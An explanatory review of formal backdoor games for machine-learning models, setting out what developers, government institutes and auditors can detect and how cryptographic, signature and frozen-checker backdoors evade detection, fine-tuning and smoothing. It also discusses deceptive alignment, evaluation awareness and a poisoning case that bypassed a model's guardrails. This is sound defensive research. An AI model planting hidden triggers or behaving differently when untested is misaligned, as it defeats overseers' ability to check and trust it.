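# Formal backdoor games and the access that overseers of frontier AI models really have

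## Backdoor games and the real defenders they stand for

A backdoor is a change to a machine-learning model that alters its behaviour on certain rare inputs but not on others. The trigger is the input, or the feature of an input, that sets off the altered behaviour. Some researchers study backdoors by experiment, planting them in real models and trying to find them. Others study them by proof, treating attack and defence as a game with fixed rules.

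Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. A bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company returns an accurate model, and the bank can confirm this on applications it has kept back. But the company has also rigged the model so that a tiny change to an application, say in the last digits of the amount requested, turns a refusal into an approval, and it sells the recipe to applicants. The bank's check will miss this because honest applications almost never contain the right digits. In a language model, the trigger might be a secret password or something that occurs more naturally. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a coding assistant that writes exploitable bugs only when the surrounding code looks American.

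Whether the bank could have found the backdoor depends on whether it holds the model itself or only sends it applications, how much computing power it has, and whether it saw the training. The story doesn't include these details. A backdoor game specifies them in advance by defining what the attacker may choose, what the defender receives and what counts as winning. Goldwasser and colleagues complain that without such definitions the field drifts into a cat-and-mouse contest, in which one group claims a better hiding method and the next a better detector.

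The game that Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define runs as follows, for models that answer only 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of ordinary inputs and an original function $f$ from some agreed class $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker, now knowing the trigger, chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, and on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.
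4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender must say which.

The attacker always knows the defender's method. A defender who guesses wins half the time, so the theorems are about whether a defender can win almost every time or can do no better than guessing.

Step 2 picks the trigger at random, which seems odd for an attack, because the defender would have no way to detect the backdoor if the attacker chose the trigger freely. The attacker could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, call either one the original, and use an input where they differ as the trigger. The defender could not tell which function had been tampered with. The attacker must also choose $f$ before seeing the trigger. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 elsewhere. If the attacker saw the trigger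 first, it could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 on the trigger, then move that 1 to a random input to make $f^*$. Either way, the defender would get a function with its 1 at a random input, along with an input that almost certainly gives 0, and could not tell the two cases apart.

### What the defender receives

Games differ mainly in what they hand the defender, and four resources do most of the work.

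The first is compute. Theorists call a method efficient if its running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, so doubling the size multiplies the work by some fixed factor. The work of an inefficient method may double each time the problem grows by a single unit. A method can be efficient by this standard and still be impractical. If its running time grows with the cube of the number of weights, it would need about $10^{33}$ steps on a model with a hundred billion weights. Defenders with unlimited compute are still worth studying, because a method that needs an impossible amount of compute may have a working approximation that needs far less.

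Defenders can have different degrees of access to the suspect model, which may or may not contain a backdoor. A defender with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. One with white-box access can also inspect the weights, activations and gradients and compute on them. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as access to raw reasoning text, the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, permission to fine-tune, or a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

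Definitions of grey-box and white-box access vary between papers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies some access to internal activations as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) extends white-box to include the training data and the pipeline that produced the model. This broader definition combines access to the weights with knowledge of how they were produced. The two are separate in the theorems, since a defender may have every weight and know nothing about where the weights came from.

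Clean data are examples with correct labels, drawn from a source the attacker does not control. The bank's held-back applications qualify if the bank knows how those loans turned out. The defender in the Christiano game can draw as many ordinary inputs as it likes, but the suspect model labels them, so if there is a backdoor, up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels may be wrong. Neither clean data nor these model-labeled inputs are likely to contain the trigger.

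The last resource is training knowledge, meaning the data, code, random seeds, checkpoints and logs from which someone could reconstruct how the model was made. Banerjee and Aarne describe a modest use of it. Developers routinely save snapshots during training and record the model's error at each one, so if someone later adds random noise to the weights, the error will be noticeably higher than the recorded value.

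### What the defender must do

Static detection is the task of deciding whether a model contains a backdoor without being given any particular input. A buyer would like to do this before installing a model, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner that does it for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Runtime detection is the less demanding task of deciding whether a given input is triggering a backdoor as the model runs. Christiano and colleagues chose the runtime version because Goldwasser and colleagues had already constructed backdoors that no efficient defender can detect statically, even with access to the weights.

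In mitigation, the defender skips detection and tries to neutralise any backdoor that may be there. The bank could run the model several times, changing the requested amount by a few random dollars each time, and use the typical answer. This would disrupt a signal hidden in the last digits. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence of this type and warn that the noise has to be larger than the attacker's change to the input, so an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan a larger change.

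How much room an attacker has to hide depends on how rich the class of functions is, which is usually measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, the rule "approve every loan below some limit", where the limit can vary, has a VC dimension of 1. Some limit gives either answer for a single applicant, but if two applicants want different amounts, no limit approves the larger loan and refuses the smaller. The richer the class, the more examples it takes to identify one function in it. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly comparable to the number of parameters, so it is enormous.

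The parameter $\varepsilon$ restricts the attacker. If it is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, any function that meets the restriction must be strange, and a defender with unlimited compute can exploit that strangeness.

### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

Christiano and his co-authors did this work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. They were interested in deceptive alignment rather than loan fraud. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system works out what behavior its training rewards, behaves well while it seems to be in training, and stops cooperating when the signs of training are absent.

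The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the original function to a model that is cooperative everywhere, and the backdoored function to a deceptively aligned model. The distribution of ordinary inputs corresponds to the training distribution, on which the two models look alike, and the trigger corresponds to an input containing some clue that training is over. Runtime detection fits this analogy well because the people running a model can monitor it on each input.

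In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the paper, Hilton (2024) presents the adversary as a worst-case assumption about the training process. This makes the analogy attractive, because a defence that beats an opponent who is trying to hide something should also beat a training process that has no intentions.

That would be a strong argument if the game's attacker were at least as free as ordinary training. Training is not an adversary, which does not hurt the argument, but the game restricts the attacker in a way that training is not restricted. In the game, the trigger is chosen at random. In a deceptively aligned model, the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning about whether it is in training, and there is no reason for that to resemble a random draw. Christiano and colleagues openly identify this as the flaw in the analogy. They explain that it is hard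 to repair because an attacker with no restrictions always wins, and any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

The flaw most weakens the encouraging results. The winning strategy for a defender with unlimited compute is to train fresh models on small samples of the suspect model's answers, take a vote of their answers on the input in question, and flag that input if the suspect model's answer differs. This works because small samples will probably not include inputs that trigger the backdoor. But if ordinary training produced a deceptive model the first time, training new models from scratch could well produce more of them, and the vote would be among models with the same fault. The Alignment Research Center concedes that its strategy seems to exploit the flaw.

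The discouraging results fare differently. A defender who loses to an attacker with a random trigger would also lose to one who could pick, so the restriction doesn't weaken them as statements about deliberate attackers. What limits them, as statements about deceptive alignment, is that the attacker wins by building a cryptographic disguise into the model, and nobody expects training to stumble on one of those. (Trained networks are already hard enough to read that Christiano and colleagues think a looser kind of disguise is a real worry.)

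In one respect, the game's defender is worse off than a real developer. The defender sees the finished function but not how the attacker made it, whereas a developer worried about deceptive alignment can watch the whole of training. This matters because the attacker's cryptographic disguise depends on a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily spot the trigger. The Center therefore suggests a variant of the game in which the defender also receives a record of the attacker's computation.

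Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, and possibly to behave differently as a result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that twelve models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A defender who relies on tests therefore cannot assume that a model that behaves well in them will also behave well in real use.

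### Three defenders and their attackers

In practice, the defender is a developer, a government institute or an external auditor. They differ in the access they receive and in whom they defend against, and the second difference determines which game is the right model for each.

A developer has the longest list of possible attackers, including strangers. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, that the text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, and that it let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. They also cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, so applying the number to them is an extrapolation. A stranger has no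 control, however, over whether the malicious text survives the developer's filters.

An insider with access to the data used in the later stages of training can read the filtering code and write examples that pass it, and a senior executive may have the authority to override security controls altogether. Banerjee and Aarne also count misaligned AI systems among the insiders, since developers increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. In the case of deceptive alignment, the training process fills the attacker's role, because there is no attacker in the ordinary sense.

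Some of these attackers have more power than others. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) distinguishes an attacker who chooses the function directly from one whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker in the Christiano game chooses the function directly, so the game is a much better model of an insider who can alter the weights than of a stranger who plants poisoned text on web pages. A developer who applies the game's impossibility theorem to poisoned web text will be more pessimistic than the theorem warrants.

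Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models that other people built. The attacker could be a foreign state that tampered with the model during its development, or the developer itself. *Conflict of Interest*, a Foundation for American Innovation commentary on government use of AI, argues that the US Center and the National Security Agency should test for models that favour the company that made them, and that military technical teams have the motive to keep out foreign backdoors.

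An external auditor has to consider the developer as a possible attacker, along with every attacker the developer faces. The bank in the loan example is in this position, because the party that trained the model also planted the backdoor. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes a version for frontier models in which a model covertly advances the interests of some person or state, possibly an executive at the company that built it, and nobody tells the auditors.

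How far a defender can rely on its other resources depends on whether the developer is a suspect. A developer looking for an outside poisoner can mostly trust its own logs and its own copy of the weights. An auditor who has to consider that the developer is lying gets the logs, data and weights from that same developer, and must first establish that they are the real ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into a scale of four assurance levels. Auditors can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues judge that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

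## Theorems that give the defender the whole model

In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker first builds its backdoored function around the random trigger. The defender then receives a complete and truthful description of the suspect model, which for a neural network means the architecture and every weight. It can therefore be sure that it has the real weights, unlike an auditor who distrusts a developer. The defender also receives the input in question, the model's answer to it, the disagreement rate $\varepsilon$, and a failure rate $\delta$ that it must not exceed. It must then accept or reject the input.

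The defender has no clean copy of the model or any other independent source of correct answers, because the suspect model labels every ordinary input the defender draws.

A class of functions is defendable if a single detection method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker. So a proof that a class is not defendable rules out any method that works for the whole class, but it leaves open whether a defender could protect the members that people actually train.

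### Unlimited compute and a vote of students

Write $d$ for the VC dimension of the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited compute can win with probability

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

and no more, where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The failure rate grows in proportion to $d\varepsilon$ until the defender is merely guessing. Defence therefore works if and only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$.

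The upper limit comes from the following attack. By the definition of VC dimension, there are $d$ inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. The attacker gives probability $\varepsilon$ to each of $d-1$ of these inputs and the remaining probability to the last one. It chooses the original function's answers on the rare inputs at random, then flips the answer at the trigger once it learns which input that is. A random pattern with one answer flipped is still random, so the weights don't help the defender, and it can only guess when it has to judge a rare input. That happens with probability $(d-1)\varepsilon$, and half the guesses are wrong.

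When $\varepsilon$ is small, the defender wins by training new models, called students, and taking their vote. Each student learns from its own sample of the suspect model's outputs and predicts the original function's output. Christiano and colleagues use a learning algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth that, after training on $m-1$ labelled examples, errs on a new input with probability at most $d/m$.

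Increasing the sample size $m$ produces a better student, but it also makes the sample more likely to include an input on which the suspect model and the original function disagree. The proof counts even one such input as a failure. Setting $m$ just above $1/(5\varepsilon)$ limits the chance of drawing one to 20%.

Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001, so the backdoored function may differ from the original on one ordinary input in 100,000. Each student gets 20,000 examples and errs at most 0.5% of the time for reasons other than contamination. The expected share of contaminated students is at most a fifth, and contamination can change the vote only if it reaches a quarter of them. With $r$ students, the probability of that is at most $e^{-r/200}$. Lowering this bound to 1% takes $200\ln 100$ students, which rounds up to 922.

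If the model is clean, the vote wrongly rejects the input at most $2d/m$ of the time, or 1%. If the model has a backdoor, ordinary student errors account for at most $4d/m$, or 2%, and contamination for another 1%. Since a coin toss decides which case the defender faces, the overall failure rate is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1\%) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2\% + 1\%) = 2\%.$$

The students use about 18.4 million answers from the suspect model in total, of which about 184 could be wrong. One big student trained on all of them would almost certainly learn from some of the wrong ones. Splitting the data ensures that wrong answers affect only a minority of the voting students. No method could get the failure rate below about 0.05% against the attack described above, so this method's rate could be reduced by at most a constant factor.

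The guarantee weakens quickly as the class gets richer. With the same $\varepsilon$, the proof guarantees nothing better than a coin toss once the VC dimension passes about 3,300, and at 100,001 no defender can beat a coin toss against the attack. If a network had a VC dimension of a hundred billion, the backdoored function would have to differ on fewer than one ordinary input in three trillion for the voting guarantee to be useful.

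The Alignment Research Center thinks a tiny $\varepsilon$ is a reasonable assumption for deceptive alignment. It argues that training data grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model that misbehaved on much more than $1/d$ of its training inputs would misbehave repeatedly during training, and training would remove the behaviour. This seems right for misbehaviour that the training process can recognise and penalise. It doesn't apply to an insider who edits the weights after training, because no further training will correct the edit.

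The voting method uses only the suspect model's answers, not its weights, so a black-box defender with unlimited compute could run it too, provided the defender knew the class of functions and could draw ordinary inputs. The matching attack succeeds even against a defender who has every weight. With unlimited compute, white-box access therefore improves the failure rate by at most a constant factor. If the weights help more than that, it must be because real defenders have limited compute.

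The Haussler algorithm takes exponential time, so a practical defender would use ordinary training instead. Each student would then require its own training run.

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a method that needs only one new model. The defender picks a function at random from the neighbourhood of the suspect model, with a probability that falls exponentially as the function's disagreement with the suspect model increases. The defender rejects the input if the two give different answers on it. The failure rate is worse than that of voting by only a logarithmic factor. A defender with the weights might approximate this method by adding random noise to them, which avoids training anything from scratch. Christiano and colleagues therefore think it is more promising than voting for catching real backdoors, though this is a hope they have not tested.

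### Reading the mechanism of a decision tree

An efficient defender can still use the voting method if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. So every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The converse is false, and the reason shows how a description of the model helps the defender.

Suppose the answers given by a class of functions are so close to random that no efficient algorithm could learn the functions from examples. Suppose also that each function has one special input, whose answer is written separately into the function's description. The attacker can always plant a backdoor by using this special case. But the defender can read the description and check whether the input it is judging is the special one, so it wins without learning anything about the rest of the function.

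Decision trees are a more natural example than that contrived class. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, goes left or right depending on the bit, and gives an answer when it reaches a leaf. If ordinary inputs are uniformly random, a defender can protect trees of polynomial size by running the suspect tree once on the input in question and rejecting the input if the tree checks too many different bits.

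This works because only a fraction $2^{-k}$ of random inputs reach a given leaf at depth $k$. Let the trigger reach depth $k$ in the original tree and depth $k^*$ in the backdoored one. Each tree gives the same answer to every input that reaches a given leaf. Since the two trees disagree on the trigger, they also disagree on every input that shares both of its leaves. Those inputs make up at least $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of the total, and the rules limit them to $\varepsilon$, so one of the two depths must be large. It is almost always $k^*$, because the attacker fixed the original tree before the trigger was drawn at random, and a tree with a limited number of leaves sends few random inputs to very deep ones.

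For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a tolerated failure rate of 1%, the defender should reject any input that reaches a leaf 17 or more levels down. At most 1% of ordinary inputs reach that depth in an honest tree. The guarantee holds as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one in ten billion.

The defender here needs no examples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the model computed its answer. They think mechanistic defences would transfer better to deceptive alignment than voting would. A deceptively aligned model must contain a mechanism that detects whether training is over, and a defender who could see it activate would not have to rely on the trigger being random or on new models being better than the old one.

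They have few examples, however, and a counterexample by Thomas Read shows that the obvious generalisation, catching a trigger in a logical formula by looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs, fails. Read wrote a formula that differs from a simple one on a single input out of $2^n$, yet every gate in it receives every combination at least one time in eight on random inputs. The backdoor becomes conspicuous only after someone rewrites the formula in an equivalent form, where one part is almost never true. A mechanistic defender may therefore have to reorganise the model before inspecting it.

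### Circuits that hide one changed answer

An attacker can make such reorganisation hopeless. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient method can defend the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits if two cryptographic tools exist. Boolean circuits are networks of logic gates, and the Alignment Research Center describes them as essentially as expressive as neural networks.

The first tool is a puncturable pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn each input into an output that looks random to anyone without the key. If the function is puncturable, the key's owner can also make a modified key that computes the same output for every input except one of the owner's choice, and reveals nothing useful about the output for that input.

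The other tool is an indistinguishability obfuscator, a program that rewrites circuits without changing what they compute. If two circuits of the same size behave identically, no efficient observer can tell which one a rewritten version came from.

The attacker uses a pseudorandom function with key $K$ as its original function, and obfuscates it. Once the attacker knows the trigger, it punctures the key at that input. The backdoored circuit outputs a stored bit on the trigger, the opposite of the correct one, and uses the punctured key on every other input. The two functions therefore differ only on the trigger. The attacker obfuscates the backdoored circuit as well.

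The proof that nobody can tell the two circuits apart relies on a third, intermediate circuit, which the attacker never uses. This circuit contains the punctured key and the correct bit.

- It behaves exactly like the original function, so the obfuscator guarantees that no efficient defender can distinguish the two.
- It differs from the backdoored circuit only in the stored bit. To someone who holds only the punctured key, the correct bit looks like a coin toss, and so does its opposite.

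Neither step gives the defender information it can use, so an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing, even though it has the entire circuit and is examining the trigger.

The defender loses this game only because its compute is limited. With unlimited compute, it would win almost every time. The backdoored circuit disagrees with the original on one input in $2^n$, while the VC dimension of the class grows only polynomially in $n$, so $\varepsilon$ is far below the threshold.

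How much this matters for real models depends on the obfuscator. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed one in 2021 from well-studied assumptions, but both *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describe it as impractical. The original function's answers also look random, so nobody would want it as a model. The theorem covers the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size, even though cryptographers have good reason to think that these are too hard to learn.

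### A backdoor in the random numbers

A bank deciding whether to install a loan model has no suspicious input to examine, so it needs static detection. Goldwasser and colleagues have a result for static detection that requires no obfuscation and applies to a training method people have used in practice.

The method, called random Fourier features, produces a network with one hidden layer. The trainer fills the hidden layer with random numbers and never changes them. Given an input $x$, each hidden unit computes

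$$\phi_i(x) = \cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\bigr),$$

where $g_i$ is a list of independent draws from a bell curve, $b_i$ is a random shift between 0 and 1, and $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Training only has to find a weight $w_i$ for each unit. The network then approves or refuses the loan according to whether $\sum_i w_i\phi_i(x)$ is positive or negative.

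The attacker changes only how the random $g_i$ are drawn. It picks a secret list of numbers $\omega$, most of them zero, and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, \omega\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. To use the backdoor, someone adds $\omega$ to an application. This shifts every cosine by a whole number of turns plus a half turn, which reverses the sign of every unit. The sum therefore changes sign too, and a refusal becomes an approval.

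The doctored $g_i$ lie in thin parallel layers, a distribution cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows $\omega$ can see the layers at once, but without $\omega$, telling the doctored $g_i$ from ordinary draws is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers depends on these problems.

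Any efficient detector for the backdoor would solve that problem. One could put numbers of unknown origin in a hidden layer, train the output weights normally, and run the detector on the finished network. So if the lattice problems are hard, no efficient detector exists, not even one that looks for odd statistical patterns inside a network.

The training data do not help the defender, because the attacker uses exactly the data the client specified and runs the prescribed algorithm on them. Revealing the random coins used in training does not help either, because the coins that matter are the numbers in the hidden layer, which the defender already has and which look random.

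This is a strong result about detection, but the backdoor is limited as a threat. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can obtain $\omega$ by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov and colleagues add that the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because an outsider without the secret can efficiently find input changes that work even better. The bank would still be unable to tell that someone had tampered with its model, but the model would have been vulnerable even without the tampering.

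The larger limitation is that the proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, a restriction that *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out. Because that distribution defines what an honest network looks like, it is possible to prove that the backdoored one looks the same. In ordinary deep learning, training changes every layer, and nobody has a formula for the weights an honest run would produce. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their backdoor could survive further training.

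Bogdanov and colleagues extend the idea to deep networks, with a different kind of backdoor. Its owner can alter any input substantially and leave the output nearly unchanged, which might let a prohibited image pass as a permitted one. The first layer must be random, frozen and much narrower than the input, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances very much. In static detection for these networks, a defender with all the weights and unlimited compute does only slightly better than guessing, and that advantage shrinks as the first layer becomes narrower relative to the input.

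This is compatible with the success of the student vote because the tasks are different. The voters judge a particular input, whereas the static defender has to decide whether anyone tampered with the network at all. An unlimited defender could search every pair of inputs and find some that the network confuses, but this would not prove tampering, because honest networks contain such pairs too. The malicious trainer differs from an honest one in knowing a secret that no efficient outsider could discover, and this knowledge leaves almost no trace in the weights.

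Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that this degree of undetectability remains a conjecture for modern networks trained end to end.

An attacker can avoid the restriction on architecture if models are obfuscated. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that honest developers obfuscate every model before releasing it, to protect trade secrets and private training data. Under that assumption, an attacker can plant a backdoor in a network trained by any method, and no efficient defender can detect it, even with the full weights. Seeing examples of backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones either. For language models, the attack uses steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text, because text has no last digits to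 adjust as numerical inputs do.

The result of Kalavasis and colleagues depends heavily on the assumption that the defender never sees a model in its ordinary form and has to tell a clean obfuscated model from a backdoored one. If other developers release ordinary weights, an obfuscated model would look suspicious for that reason alone, and an auditor with enough authority could refuse to accept it. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Their result is more useful as a warning that white-box access would lose most of its value to an auditor if developers adopted strong obfuscation.

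### Whether training knowledge rescues the defender

In the circuit attack, no efficient defender can detect the backdoor from the circuit alone. A defender who also had the original key $K$ could expose the trigger with one evaluation, by using $K$ to compute the correct answer and comparing it with the suspect model's.

The Alignment Research Center suggests a variant of the game that would reveal the key through the attacker's computational trace, the full record of the steps it took to produce the function. A complete trace would also defeat the random-features backdoor, because it would show the attacker choosing $\omega$. No theorem yet shows that a trace makes efficient defence possible in general, and the Center says only that it might. Its other suggestions include limiting the attacker's compute, which would matter if obfuscation still requires a lot of compute.

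Revealed coins, meaning the random numbers used in training, are a much weaker form of training knowledge. In the random-features attack, the defender can have the data, the code, the hidden layer's random numbers and the finished weights, and can rerun the training to confirm that they fit together. This check passes because the attacker tampered with how the random numbers were generated, then ran the rest of the algorithm honestly. A training record protects the defender only if it includes the source of the random numbers.

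The proposed game would have to deal with this too, because a trace that could begin with a ready-made obfuscated circuit would contain no key and give the defender no information. Someone has to specify where the trace starts and make sure that the attacker controlled nothing before that point.

A developer worried about deceptive alignment in its own model is in a good position here because it can generate its own random numbers. But the record of an ordinary training run consists of an enormous number of small changes to the weights, with no entry labelled as the secret key, and somebody would have to work out which changes mattered. Christiano and colleagues claim only that access to the training process may provide enough information.

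When the trainer is the suspect, the defender needs proof. Goldwasser and colleagues consider verifiable delegation, in which the trainer runs an agreed algorithm and gives the client a mathematical proof that it did so correctly. The client can check the proof with far less work than the training took. Because their own backdoors tamper only with the initial randomness, an ordinary proof of correct training would not catch them. They list three ways to close the gap:

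- The client supplies the random numbers as part of the input.
- The trainer proves that it sampled the numbers correctly.
- A group of servers generates the numbers jointly, by a coin-flipping protocol that works as long as at least one server is honest.

Supplying the numbers is the simplest option, and with random Fourier features part of the check takes almost no work. Training never changes the hidden layer, so the bank could send the numbers and later confirm that the finished network contains them. It would need a proof only for the output weights. In an ordinary deep network, training overwrites the initial values, so the bank would need a proof that covers the whole training run.

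If the trainer picks the random numbers itself, a short seed for a standard public generator is better evidence that they weren't doctored than a long list of the numbers. The client can expand the seed and check that it gives the numbers the trainer used, and a cheating trainer would have to find a seed that happened to produce doctored ones. Without this kind of check, the client has to trust that the numbers the trainer hands over were chosen at random.

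Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing a proof of this sort takes the trainer considerably more work than the training itself, which is a heavy burden when training already strains the budget. They hope the proof technology will improve.

They consider another limit more serious. Verifiable delegation suits a client who knows exactly what computation it wants and is only renting the hardware. Often the client is also paying for expertise, and the trainer chooses the data, architecture and algorithm. A proof that the trainer followed its chosen procedure does not show that it chose the procedure honestly. An external auditor of a frontier model faces this problem, since the developer designed the entire procedure and will usually have finished training before the auditor arrives.

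## Theorems for a defender with queries, clean samples or known triggers

A defender with black-box access is much easier to fool than one who has the weights. The attacker needs only a standard digital signature, with no obfuscation or special type of network. The defender still has some protection if it knows roughly what form the correct answers take. Examples of the backdoor being triggered can also help, depending on how the attacker planted it.

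### A signature only the attacker can write

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler version of this backdoor that uses a checksum. Suppose each loan application is a long list of numbers. The attacker divides the list into $k$ groups and secretly decides, for each group, whether the count of non-negative numbers should be odd or even. The attacker then adds a small component to the model. If all $k$ groups match the secret pattern, this component determines the answer from the sign of one chosen number. Otherwise, the original model's answer is used.

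A random application matches with probability $2^{-k}$. With $k = 128$ groups, a bank that tried a billion random applications a second would need about $10^{22}$ years to find a match. The attacker can make any application match by flipping the sign of at most one number per group, plus the number that sets the answer.

Anyone who reads the component or collects enough doctored applications learns the checksum's pattern. The attacker can avoid this problem by using a digital signature instead. The owner of a secret signing key can produce a valid signature for any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one, even after seeing valid signatures on many other messages. Such schemes exist as long as some functions are easy to compute and hard to invert, an assumption behind almost all of cryptography.

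To use one, the attacker treats each input as a main part $w$, a single bit $y$ and a block $z$ long enough to hold a signature. If $h$ is the original model, with answers $1$ and $-1$, the backdoored model is

$$\tilde h(w,y,z)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,z) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attacker sets $y$ to choose the answer, signs the result, and writes the signature into $z$. With a signature of $k$ bits, this changes at most $k+1$ bits of the input.

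The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. To find one, a defender would have to forge a signature, which no efficient method can do. So whatever queries the defender chooses, it will almost certainly get the same answers the original model would have given, and comparing them with answers from a trusted copy of the original wouldn't help.

Seeing doctored applications doesn't help either, because each signature is valid only for its own application. The dishonest company could therefore sell approvals to thousands of applicants without any of them learning to make their own, whereas a single example reveals the secret of the random-features backdoor.

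The model contains only the public key, so even a defender with all the weights can't find an input that sets off the backdoor. But the defender may be able to see the signature checker, which a loan model without a backdoor wouldn't need. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the checker. They show that a four-layer network can check certain lattice-based signatures, so the checker might look fairly natural inside a large model, but they can't prove that it would go unnoticed. Of all the theorems about backdoors, this one is the clearest argument for giving an auditor the weights.

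### Further training leaves the checker alone

The bank might try to destroy a hidden backdoor by training the model a little more on the bank's own data. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in that weight would affect the error on the training examples. Nobody at the bank can make a valid signature, so none of its examples contains one, and the checker outputs "no" on all of them.

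If the checker's last unit is a ReLU, which outputs exactly zero for any negative input, small changes to the weights behind it don't change that zero output. Their gradients are zero, so gradient descent never moves them, while the rest of the model trains normally. An auditor who can fine-tune the model but not see its weights would therefore gain little against this backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, more generally, that an attacker can make an entire network immune to gradient descent. The attacker places three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight can spoil at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, whatever the bank is training the model to do. The new network computes the same function but is about three times as large and one layer deeper.

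An attacker would do better to freeze only the checker, because a bank that fine-tuned a fully frozen model and saw no change at all would become suspicious. The proof works only because gradients measure the effect of one weight at a time. It does not rule out that random noise added to every weight at once could spoil two copies together, or that a white-box defender could find the checker and cut it out.

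### Smoothing and the size of the trigger

The bank's other option is randomised smoothing, the defence that runs the model on many noisy versions of an application and averages the answers.

Suppose the model gives a score between $-1$ and $1$, and let $\bar h(x)$ be its average score when the defender adds bell-curve noise of size $\sigma$ to each number in $x$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

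$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')|\;\le\;\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert ,$$

where $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance between them. If the attacker's change to an application has length 1 and the noise has size 10, the smoothed score can move by at most 0.38. This holds for any model at all, so the bank needn't trust the company that trained it.

Smoothing also takes fairly few queries. The number depends on the precision the bank wants, not on the length of the application. The bank needs about 1,060 queries to be 99% sure that the average is within 0.1 of the true value, and about 106,000 to be equally sure that it is within 0.01.

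Smoothing can make the model less accurate. If ordinary applications are spread evenly over some region, it adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt n$ to the model's average error, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $n$ is the number of entries in an application and $L$ measures how quickly the correct score can change. For 100 entries and $L=0.001$, noise of size 10 could add up to 0.2 to the error, and noise of size 100 could add up to 2, the entire range of scores. The bank can measure the actual loss of accuracy on applications whose outcomes it knows.

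The bank therefore has to know how large the attacker's change is to choose the noise well. If the attacker learns that the noise has size 10, it can use a change of length 10. The bound is then 3.8, which is more than the scores can differ, so it guarantees nothing. The attacker can also protect its signature with an error-correcting code, so the checker can still read it despite moderate noise. In the worst case, enough noise to stop the backdoor would also make the model useless on honest applications. Goldwasser and colleagues hope that the bank would notice such large changes by other means.

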